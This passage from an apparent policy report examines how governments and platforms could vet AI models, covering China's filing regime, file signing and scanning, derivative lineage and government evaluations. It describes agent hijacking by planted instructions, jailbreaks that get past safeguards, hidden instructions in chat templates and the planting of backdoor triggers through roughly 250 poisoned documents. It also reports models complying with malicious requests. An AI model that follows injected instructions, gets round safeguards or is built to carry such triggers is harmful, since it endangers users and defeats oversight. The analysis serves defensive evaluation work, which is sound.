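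By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest regular notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New registrations overtook new filings in the first ten months of 2026, by 520 to 497, which suggests that more companies are choosing to build on a model someone else has filed.

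The total is tiny compared with the 3 million models on Hugging Face. China's regulator can keep up because it examines services that companies offer to the public and ignores most of what developers upload. A filing therefore provides little information about any particular file of weights. The same notice records only one change to an existing filing in September and October, although Chinese companies update their models often. Under the 2025 standard, providers should repeat their own assessment after an important update. Most updates probably get no other review, so a service can keep its filing number while the model behind it changes.

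The notice also requires applications already on the market to display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Customers can then check the number against the public list. This rule would have been useful in the Composer 2 case, but it is weaker for derivatives, since a company that files a fine-tuned model under a new name can presumably display only the new name.

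### Content first, security second

The tests cover 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. The next nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are business offences such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The list does not mention malware or weapons. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others.

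A developer can't pass both refusal tests by making a model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, and these must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The developer therefore has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

Some effects of this training stay in the weights when a model is run abroad, which helps explain the answers that Chinese models give about Tiananmen on American servers. Keyword filters are part of the service and aren't in the weights, so a model may answer more freely on someone else's computer than in its developer's own app.

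Security gets much less attention. TC260-003 told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for models that could help users write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard drops both the passage and a required check on the supply chain for chips and software.

The standard adds a requirement that providers regularly inspect their models for backdoors. Assessors check that the provider has a technical method for finding and handling backdoors, and records of using it. The standard sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider could pass with a poor method and good records. The 1,000-question test is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that the method missed, because its questions probably won't contain the trigger that activates it.

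The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so one heading can easily cover very different aims. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a companion draft standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The translation comes with a note that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

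The procedure of using question banks, samples and pass marks isn't specific to censorship, and a laboratory could use it to measure how often a model helps with cyberattacks. It became a form of content control because China gave it to the agency that polices online speech, and the list of risks reflects that agency's work. Just Security uses the Chinese system to argue that the United States would be entitled to require its own tests if they were neutral and technical. That is a fair answer to a complaint from Beijing, but once companies need approval to reach the public, officials can add a new aim by adding a category of questions, and developers have to comply. American courts and newspapers would make this harder to do quietly, though the American proposal to test models for ideological alignment shows that officials in the United States are tempted too.

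Companies subject to the tests helped write them. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud were among the drafters of both documents, and DeepSeek joined them for the 2025 version. These companies know what a developer can realistically measure, but they also have an interest in tests they can pass. Neither list of drafters includes a foreign AI developer.

### How Apple got in

A foreign company must file on the same terms as a Chinese one, but the leading American chatbots are absent from China. *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available there. The filing rule is only part of the reason. OpenAI cut off developers in China from its programming interface in July 2024, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there either, so a much easier filing process would not bring in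 companies that don't want to apply.

Apple launched its AI features, Apple Intelligence, outside China in late 2024, and Alibaba's chairman confirmed in February 2025 that the two companies would work together in China. The regulator did not announce the filing for Apple's service until July 2026, when it listed the service with six others that run on phones, according to Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). In October, Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had clearance too.

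That filing covered only iPhones. In November Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed another for iPads and Mac laptops, according to *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026), from 凤凰网. A test version had opened to users on 4 November, and Apple planned the full release for December, about two years behind the rest of the world. Reuters reports that the company was adapting its features to Chinese regulations, though Apple's own negotiations and engineering may account for some of the delay.

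Reuters' sources say Apple also trained its own model for China, with Alibaba's support. This would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own model there. Apple could afford a local partner, a local subsidiary and a model for a single country. A small foreign developer with a good open-weight model could not, but a Chinese company might build a service on the model and file that service. The 2024 clause prevented this unless the foreign base model had also been through filing, but the 2025 standard no longer prevents it.

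The 2025 standard also requires providers of services that run on a device to include a security module that screens the model's output against a keyword library, keeps logs and updates its word lists when the device is online. Vetting a model before release isn't enough for a regulator that wants to control what the model produces on millions of phones. But these duties apply to companies that provide a service, not to a hobbyist who downloads weights and runs them at home.

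### The separate block on Hugging Face

Since 2023, people in mainland China have needed a workaround, such as a virtual private network or a mirror site, to reach Hugging Face. The Chinese authorities gave no public explanation for the block. It is separate from the filing system, although people sometimes treat it as part of that system, and ending one would not end the other. Filing depends on what a service does and whether it passes the tests. The block covers the whole site, so it cuts off DeepSeek's models there along with Meta's, even though DeepSeek has filed its own service in China. Even if China lifted the block, a company would still have to file before offering the public a chatbot built on a model from the site.

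Chinese alternatives existed before the block. Alibaba launched ModelScope in November 2022, months before the interim measures. Gitee is an older Chinese code-sharing site that the industry ministry chose in 2020 to lead work on a national open-source platform. It later began hosting AI models too. The block gave developers in China a strong reason to move to these sites. The filing rule gave them little reason to move, because it doesn't require anyone to download a model from a Chinese hub. Alibaba would have had commercial reasons to promote ModelScope in any case, because developers who find a model there can run it on Alibaba's cloud.

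Gitee is also an example of vetting the hub itself instead of services. In May 2022 it closed its public code repositories to outside viewers and required a manual review before each could reopen. Developers complained that Gitee had hidden their projects without warning. The closure came much closer to splitting a community than the filing rule does, because it stopped developers from sharing work with one another before any of them had offered a product to the public.

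Chinese companies nevertheless publish their models on Hugging Face, which the filing rule doesn't prevent. TC260-003 defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public within mainland China, so posting weights for foreign developers to download doesn't count. The companies also benefit greatly from publishing, because foreign developers improve and adapt the models at no cost to them, and hosts abroad offer the models to customers who would never sign up for a Chinese service. Licence terms like Kimi K3's can also bring in money from some of that use.

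As a result, an American developer can download a new Qwen model from Hugging Face within minutes of its release, while a developer in China needs a mirror, a private network or a copy on a domestic hub to get an American one. Developers in both countries can still get each other's models, but it is harder for them to work together, because a Chinese programmer who finds a copy of a model on ModelScope doesn't automatically see the bug reports and discussions that other users post on Hugging Face.

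## Checking a model's files and origin before it is listed

An American vetted platform would need to approve particular files, rather than services as China's filing system does, because developers download the files and run them on their own machines. Before anyone tests how a model behaves, the platform has to find out who published its files, whether anyone has altered them since, what went into them, and whether they are safe to open.

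The American proposals do not specify most of this procedure, but the tools for it exist. Before listing a model, a platform could confirm the publisher's identity, verify its signature, record a fingerprint of each file, read the bill of materials, scan the files for hidden code and convert them to a safer format. These checks require few resources and work well for an original release from a known company, but much less well for derivatives.

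### Fingerprints and signatures

Suppose Alibaba submits a new Qwen model. The platform first checks that the submission really comes from Alibaba, since impostors sometimes upload malicious models under names that resemble popular ones. It then computes each file's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash. A developer who later gets a copy from Hugging Face, ModelScope or a private disk can compute the hashes again and compare them with the platform's public list of approved hashes, so the platform doesn't need to host any models.

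A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, not that it was the right file to begin with, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. A signature fills part of that gap. The publisher's software writes a manifest that lists every file with its hash, as Red Hat describes in *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, and the publisher signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the key's holder signed exactly those files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented an industry standard for this in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

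A valid signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. DeepSeek can sign a model as validly as Nvidia can. Nesbitt (2026) writes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that on sites that sign whatever their users upload, a release pushed with stolen credentials gets the same signature as a genuine one.

An attestation is a signed statement about a file. A vetted platform could use one to certify that the file with a given hash passed a named test on a given date. Buyers could then see whether a model had passed a malware scan, a refusal test or both.

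Some large publishers already sign their models. Nvidia has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, has worked with Google's Kaggle hub on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload.

Users rarely check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that checking a signature when a server downloads a model is still manual. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined code from 817 software projects that used models with security warnings and found no recurring pattern that verified where a model came from. A platform could check each publisher's signature once for everybody, but a user's computer would still have to confirm that it had received the listed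 file. Companies can automate that confirmation with an admission controller, a program that decides what a group of servers may run.

### The bill of materials

The AI bill of materials that the House committees want should also name each component's licence. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe AI models, but few companies use them that way. According to Anchore's *Open source AI models*, most software bills of materials leave models out. Anchore sells tools for producing these documents, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out the gap, but the experience of Composer 2's customers suggests that the gap exists.

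A bill of materials is useful because a computer can act on it. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrated a server cluster that read a model's bill of materials and blocked the model because of its licence, even though its signature was valid. A similar rule could alert a large hosting company that Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot, or stop a federal agency from installing a product that contains a DeepSeek model.

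However, the publisher writes the bill of materials. Signing it stops anyone else from altering it but doesn't make it true. A platform can check some entries, such as the licence and the number of parameters. It can't check the list of training data if the developer keeps the data secret, as nearly all developers do.

Legal duties could make the entries more reliable. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed national registries of the most advanced models. Developers would report each model's size, architecture, training data, computing power and test results before deployment, and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Governments would fine developers who didn't comply and require other companies to use only registered models. The proposal sets no safety standard for registration, so registering a model would only make its developer known and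 accountable. Most advocates of vetting want more than this, but under such a rule governments could have fined a developer for not declaring its base model.

### Files that run code when they open

Some model files can run harmful code as soon as someone loads them. Many developers save models with pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and a small interpreter carries them out in order when the file is loaded. Most of the instructions create numbers and lists, but a few can fetch any function installed on the computer and run it with inputs that the file's author chose.

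An attacker can therefore insert an instruction that steals passwords or installs other software. The weights can still be good, and the model can still work as advertised afterwards.

A safetensors file holds only a model's weights and a description of how they are arranged, so it contains no code to run. GGUF, the format popular for running models on ordinary computers, also restricts files to data.

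Pickle is nevertheless still in use. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM had published some of these files, and the most popular was downloaded 7.2 million times a month. A platform that refused pickle would turn away reputable publishers as well as attackers, at least until they converted their files.

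### How often scanners are wrong

The figure that advocates of vetting cite most often comes from Protect AI, a security firm that scans models for Hugging Face. *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the firm had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. These are findings, not files as Fedasiuk describes them, and one model can produce many. Protect AI also flags any ability to run arbitrary code, whatever its purpose. The results therefore show how many models could carry an attack of this kind, but are little evidence of how many actually contain one.

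The number of real attacks is probably far smaller. JFrog, another firm that scans for Hugging Face, reviewed all the models on the site that pickle scans had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog was promoting its own scanner at the time, but Qin and colleagues independently reached a similar result. They inspected by hand the 21 pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe and found them all harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a routine Python function that attackers also use.

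To compare scanners, Qin and colleagues assembled 959 harmless pickle files and 92 malicious ones. DITTO is their own tool.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only the files that each scanner could read. They overstate PickleScan's performance, because the malicious set includes seven files whose packaging kept all three older scanners from reading them. A vetted platform should refuse any file that its scanner can't read.

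False alarms matter because somebody has to investigate them. If the two tools' error rates held for the 9,544 pickle files in the popular repositories, PickleScan would flag about 2,700 harmless files and DITTO would flag about 67, which a small team could check by hand.

The older scanners mostly look for the names of risky functions. DITTO steps through a file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether each risky function is doing something needed to load a model. This takes about four seconds per file. DITTO made no mistakes with a Google model but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with a small OpenAI model, though these were demonstrations that did no real harm. Its default is a DeepSeek model, so CAISI, as part of a civilian agency, would probably need an exception from the DeepSeek ban to run the scanner as its makers tested it.

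DITTO's results are good enough to justify requiring a scan before a model is listed. But a set of 92 malicious files, most from earlier research, can't show how a scanner would perform against a new attack by a well-funded intelligence service.

### What conversion leaves behind

After scanning, the platform could load a pickle file once on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and discard the instructions. The converted file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature no longer covers it. The publisher has to sign the converted file, or the platform has to sign it and record which original it came from.

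Running a model takes more than its weights, so a typical release also includes configuration files, a template that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads, and sometimes Python code for an unusual design. An attacker who alters the template can add hidden instructions to every conversation without changing the weights. Pillar Security disclosed a weakness of this type in 2025, and Fedasiuk reports that Hugging Face declined to classify it as a security issue.

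Publishers often sign a model's weights but leave its templates and configuration files unsigned, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), a study of attacks on those files. The attack it describes fails if the publisher signs every file and the user's software checks them all before running the model. A platform should therefore approve all of a model's files together, including the template.

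The code that comes with a model is harder to deal with. A widely used library lets developers run any of it by changing one setting, and Nguyen and colleagues found projects that had done so for models with public security warnings. JFrog also found that a model Hugging Face had marked safe downloaded a second, malicious model as it loaded. Checking the first model's hash would not have revealed what the second contained.

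The program that opens a file can have flaws too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two tools advertised as offering safer ways to load models. Each vulnerability let a malicious file run code, although the tools' newer formats were supposed to hold only data. The developers have since fixed them. The researchers also showed that attackers could have spread such files through Hugging Face without its scanners detecting them. Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs they studied that documented any scanning.

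A strict platform could accept only safetensors or GGUF weights, templates that its staff had reviewed, and model designs that well-maintained libraries already support. These rules would remove most of the known ways to attack a computer through a model file, but a model that met them all could still have a backdoor in its weights. They would also delay some of the newest models, which often depend on their own code for the first few weeks, when developers are most interested in them.

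### Derivatives with missing parents

People who upload a derivative model to Hugging Face can tag its page with the name of the base model. The site uses these tags to link models into families. The tag is optional, and a false entry looks the same as a true one.

Nguyen and colleagues traced 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged and found that 22.2% had a declared parent model, though flagged models may not be typical. Not all of the other 77.8% have an undeclared parent, since some developers train models from scratch. A vetting body can't use the parent tag to tell an original model from an undeclared derivative, because the tag is empty for both.

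Even when developers declare which model theirs is based on, the link does little to spread warnings. One flagged sentiment-classification model had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned versions. Only four of those versions had moved to safetensors. The other 20 kept the older file type that had prompted the warning, and Hugging Face's scanners hadn't checked most of them. A developer who found one of these versions first could easily miss the warning on the parent model's page.

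A compressed model's parent is usually obvious from its name, but nobody can confirm that the person who compressed it changed nothing else. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could rebuild each file from its published inputs and get exactly the same bytes. Of the 198 repositories with usable files, none recorded enough information to do this. GGUF has no field for the software environment used to compress the model, and small differences in how computers round numbers can change the resulting file.

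The remedy looks fairly easy. Liu and Tsai first followed the published instructions for four well-documented repositories and failed to reproduce any of the main compressed files. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for compressing each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. Publishers could record both details with almost no effort, and a platform could then rebuild a compressed model from the approved original and compare the hashes.

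Rebuilding a compressed model exactly from the original proves that nobody tampered with the compression, but the compressed model may still be unsafe. An attacker can prepare an original that behaves well until someone compresses it. Testing only the original would miss this, so a platform also needs to test the compressed version that people will run.

### Reading ancestry from the weights

If the tag is missing, examiners can compare the models' weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative tends to be much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model of the same design. The comparison is easy to get wrong, as a public dispute in South Korea showed in January 2026.

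The South Korean government was backing five teams to build national AI models that didn't depend on foreign ones. The head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up, alleged that one team, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. The main evidence was that certain layers of the two models had a cosine similarity close to 1. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and a score of 1 means the directions are identical.

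The test compared layers that hold scaling factors, which usually start at 1 and stay positive during training. Lists of such numbers point in nearly the same direction whichever model they come from. For example, (1, 1.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 1, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Critics showed that unrelated models also scored highly on the test. Upstage presented its training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public session, and its accuser apologised.

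Another team, Naver, faced a better-founded complaint. Naver acknowledged that its model used a vision encoder, the component that converts images into numbers, from Alibaba's Qwen. The science ministry let teams borrow published designs but expected them to train their own weights. It dropped Naver from the project later that month.

Upstage's logs settled whether it had trained its model from scratch, which the weights alone had not. A platform could ask for the same evidence from any developer that makes this claim. South Korea's rule, however, suited a project meant to build national expertise. A security body would care about Naver's borrowed encoder only if the encoder might be unsafe, which the body could test.

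Comparing weights will mainly catch careless copying. Extensive retraining or merging can blur the resemblance, and distillation leaves no inherited weights to find.

### When a Chinese model stops being Chinese

When it emerged that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Composer 2 is mostly American by that measure, but it is still derived from a Chinese model.

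Whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese-developed could soon have legal consequences. SpaceX had agreed by July to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to a CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. SpaceX is a major federal contractor, and the House committees want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work. If such a ban took effect and covered Composer 2, SpaceX's engineers couldn't use their own company's coding tool on government projects.

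A threshold based on computing power would be a poor security rule. Companies could pass it with extra training that achieved nothing, and even extensive genuine training might leave a backdoor in place. A rule that applied to any model with inherited weights would be harder to evade, but it would also cover Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2 and most of the large American open models released in 2026.

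The rule should depend on which danger it is meant to reduce. Ancestry matters for sabotage, because a flaw in Kimi's weights could persist in Composer 2. For data collection, the location of the servers matters more. For economic dependence, it matters whether Cursor could build its next model without Moonshot's next release. A platform should record the ancestry and let buyers apply the rule that fits their own risk, because a label of just "Chinese" or "American" would leave out most of the information they need.

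### Whether approval should pass to derivatives

Approving derivatives automatically would be unsafe, since anyone could fine-tune an approved model to do harm and keep the certificate. The rule for derivatives should depend on what the new developer changed.

| Change to an approved model | Should approval carry over? | What the platform should check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy on another site | Yes | The hashes match |
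| Conversion from pickle to safetensors | Yes | Every weight is identical, and the other files are unchanged |
| Compression | Only in part | The platform can rebuild the file, and the compressed model passes the behaviour tests |
| Adapter | No | The adapter and its base model pass the tests together |
| Fine-tuning or merging | No | The new model passes the tests itself |

A platform should pass warnings from a base model to its derivatives more readily than approvals. If researchers find a flaw in a base model, the platform should mark every known derivative as suspect until someone shows it is unaffected. This would have helped users of the 24 versions of the sentiment model. It also gives honest developers a reason to declare which model they built on, since they would hear about its flaws sooner.

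Qwen alone gains about 200 derivatives a day, so most derivatives would never be examined individually. If American cloud companies were allowed to host only examined models, developers could no longer rent the unexamined derivatives from them, even when nobody had found anything wrong with those models.

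## What tests can find in a model's behaviour

Once a vetted platform has identified a model's files and made them safe to open, its examiners can run the model and see what it does. Government laboratories already do this well enough to compare how models respond to known attacks and how skilled they are at hacking. They are much less likely to find behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden, because a test reveals only the behaviour that its questions trigger.

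### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

The best-known results come from NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines, so the results apply to the model a developer would download, without any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

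To test for agent hijacking, CAISI planted malicious instructions meant to divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, also complied with 94% of malicious requests, the figure Fedasiuk cites, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

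Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", which is an awkward start for CAISI because it wants companies everywhere to trust its evaluations. Its later work gives some reason to trust it anyway. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but CAISI (2026) published the finding that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks.

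The V4 Pro evaluation also shows why independent tests are worth having. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that were never public, so no developer could have trained on them. On that list, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

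### Newer results on hijacking and malicious requests

CAISI's most detailed recent study, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), reports that the model resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. The testers gave the model a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and hid attacks in each. For every model, they used practice scenarios to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then tested that attack in new scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

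An attacker can also invent new attacks. In earlier CAISI experiments, attacks written for one model raised the hijacking success rate from 11% to 81%, and CAISI concluded that hijacking tests need to adapt to each model. For GLM-5.2, it used an automated system that proposes attacks and searches for stronger ones. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This part of the study covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking is tentative.

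The comparison also favours the closed models, because CAISI tested them with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without filters. That is fair for a buyer choosing between a finished American service and a Chinese model run on the buyer's own servers, but it is weaker evidence of which model is sounder without filters.

Whether GLM-5.2 refuses to help attackers depends heavily on how they ask. CAISI gave it 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, with no overtly malicious framing, it never refused in up to 300 messages. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. The biology test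 measured how detailed the answers were but didn't check whether they were correct.

GLM-5.2 would therefore probably have passed a certification based on the 30 blunt requests, but it would have failed one based on the exploit tasks. Its willingness to work on exploits isn't clearly a fault, since Hugging Face's investigators needed exactly that in the same month.

A model's political slant can vary with the language of the question. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and measured the share of Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the slant.

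### How well the models can hack

Testers can measure hacking ability more reliably than hidden intentions, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reached the same conclusion using its own narrow cyber tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of the two tests, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working exploits, and gets partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American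 models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step path to full control, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, poorly protected companies at most. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

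The institutes published these results a week after Moonshot released the model as a service and four days before it planned to publish the weights, so an official warning could still, in theory, influence the release. But testing this quickly meant testing less. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and their assessment doesn't cover hijacking or political slant.

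They describe Kimi K3 as significantly below the frontier, which is accurate but may give false comfort. CNAS argues for judging Chinese models by their absolute capabilities, and a model below the frontier could still threaten a company with a weak network. However, absolute pass marks need stable measurements. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on an exploit benchmark in CAISI's July report and 24% on the same benchmark in the joint assessment, perhaps because the set-ups differed. With a pass mark of 22%, the model would have fallen below the mark in one test and above it in the other.

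Open models have since improved quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Later that month, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. It also reported that the same techniques failed against Claude, but this compares a bare model with a service that has extra protection. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

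By December, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic restricts access to, in UK AISI's tests. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi took over a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show which is better. Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. The institute estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Tests of closed models can therefore warn defenders about what anyone will soon be able to download, even where no government can prevent it.

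### CrowdStrike's experiment with political wording

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The best public example is the insecure code that DeepSeek's R1 wrote when prompts touched on sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes it in detail.

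CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They gave the model each task along with a standing instruction that it was a helpful coding assistant. They then added phrases irrelevant to the task, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They tried 121 combinations of phrases and ran every prompt five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

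With no added phrases in the instruction, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, compared with 16% for one Western open model (Uren, 2025, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*). When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. The widely quoted "50%" is this relative increase. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

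Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, and some arithmetic supports that. The test covered 121 combinations of phrases, with 250 answers for each. If the phrases had no effect and every answer were an independent draw, the worst combination would still probably come out about six points above the baseline by chance. The Tibet result was eight points above it, so that result alone is weaker evidence than it looks, though chance is a less plausible explanation for the pattern across several sensitive subjects. The grader also agreed with a human on only 91% of a sample of 85 answers, but random grading errors would tend to narrow the gap between two sets of answers, so they are unlikely to have created it.

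CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour changes its behaviour elsewhere. A model trained to satisfy China's content rules may learn negative associations with Falun Gong that make its code worse when a coding task mentions the group. CrowdStrike presents this as a possibility and did not test it. A programmer in Lhasa would get insecure code whether or not the flaw was deliberate, but a developer who caused it by accident would have good reason to fix it.

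CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama, an American model from Meta, on R1's answers. This model often showed even stronger biases than R1. A platform that checked only where the weights came from would have missed the source of the problem.

AI models also often write insecure code without any political trigger. The Hacker News (2025) reports that OX Security asked three popular AI coding tools to build a simple wiki, and all three produced the same serious flaw, even when the request included the word "secure". A company that reviews all AI-written code before using it would catch many flaws, whether or not a political trigger caused them.

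A government laboratory could easily run CrowdStrike's experiment on every model it tests, by giving the same task with and without a sensitive phrase and comparing the results. The method works because examiners can guess which subjects Beijing considers sensitive, but they can't guess a trigger that an attacker chose to be obscure.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose an attacker wants a coding model to leave a security hole whenever a prompt contains a certain odd phrase. The attacker writes documents in which the phrase appears just before flawed code and publishes them where developers collect training text. As the model learns to predict what comes next in each document, it learns to follow the phrase with flawed code. Since the phrase almost never appears elsewhere, the model behaves normally in ordinary tests. Putting such documents into the training data is called poisoning.

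*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model respond to a planted trigger at every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. People had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

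The planted behaviour was harmless, since the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. The leading open models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for them or for a more complicated behaviour. Still, anyone who can publish web pages can write 250 of them. The victim could as easily be an American developer as a Chinese one, and neither would necessarily know.

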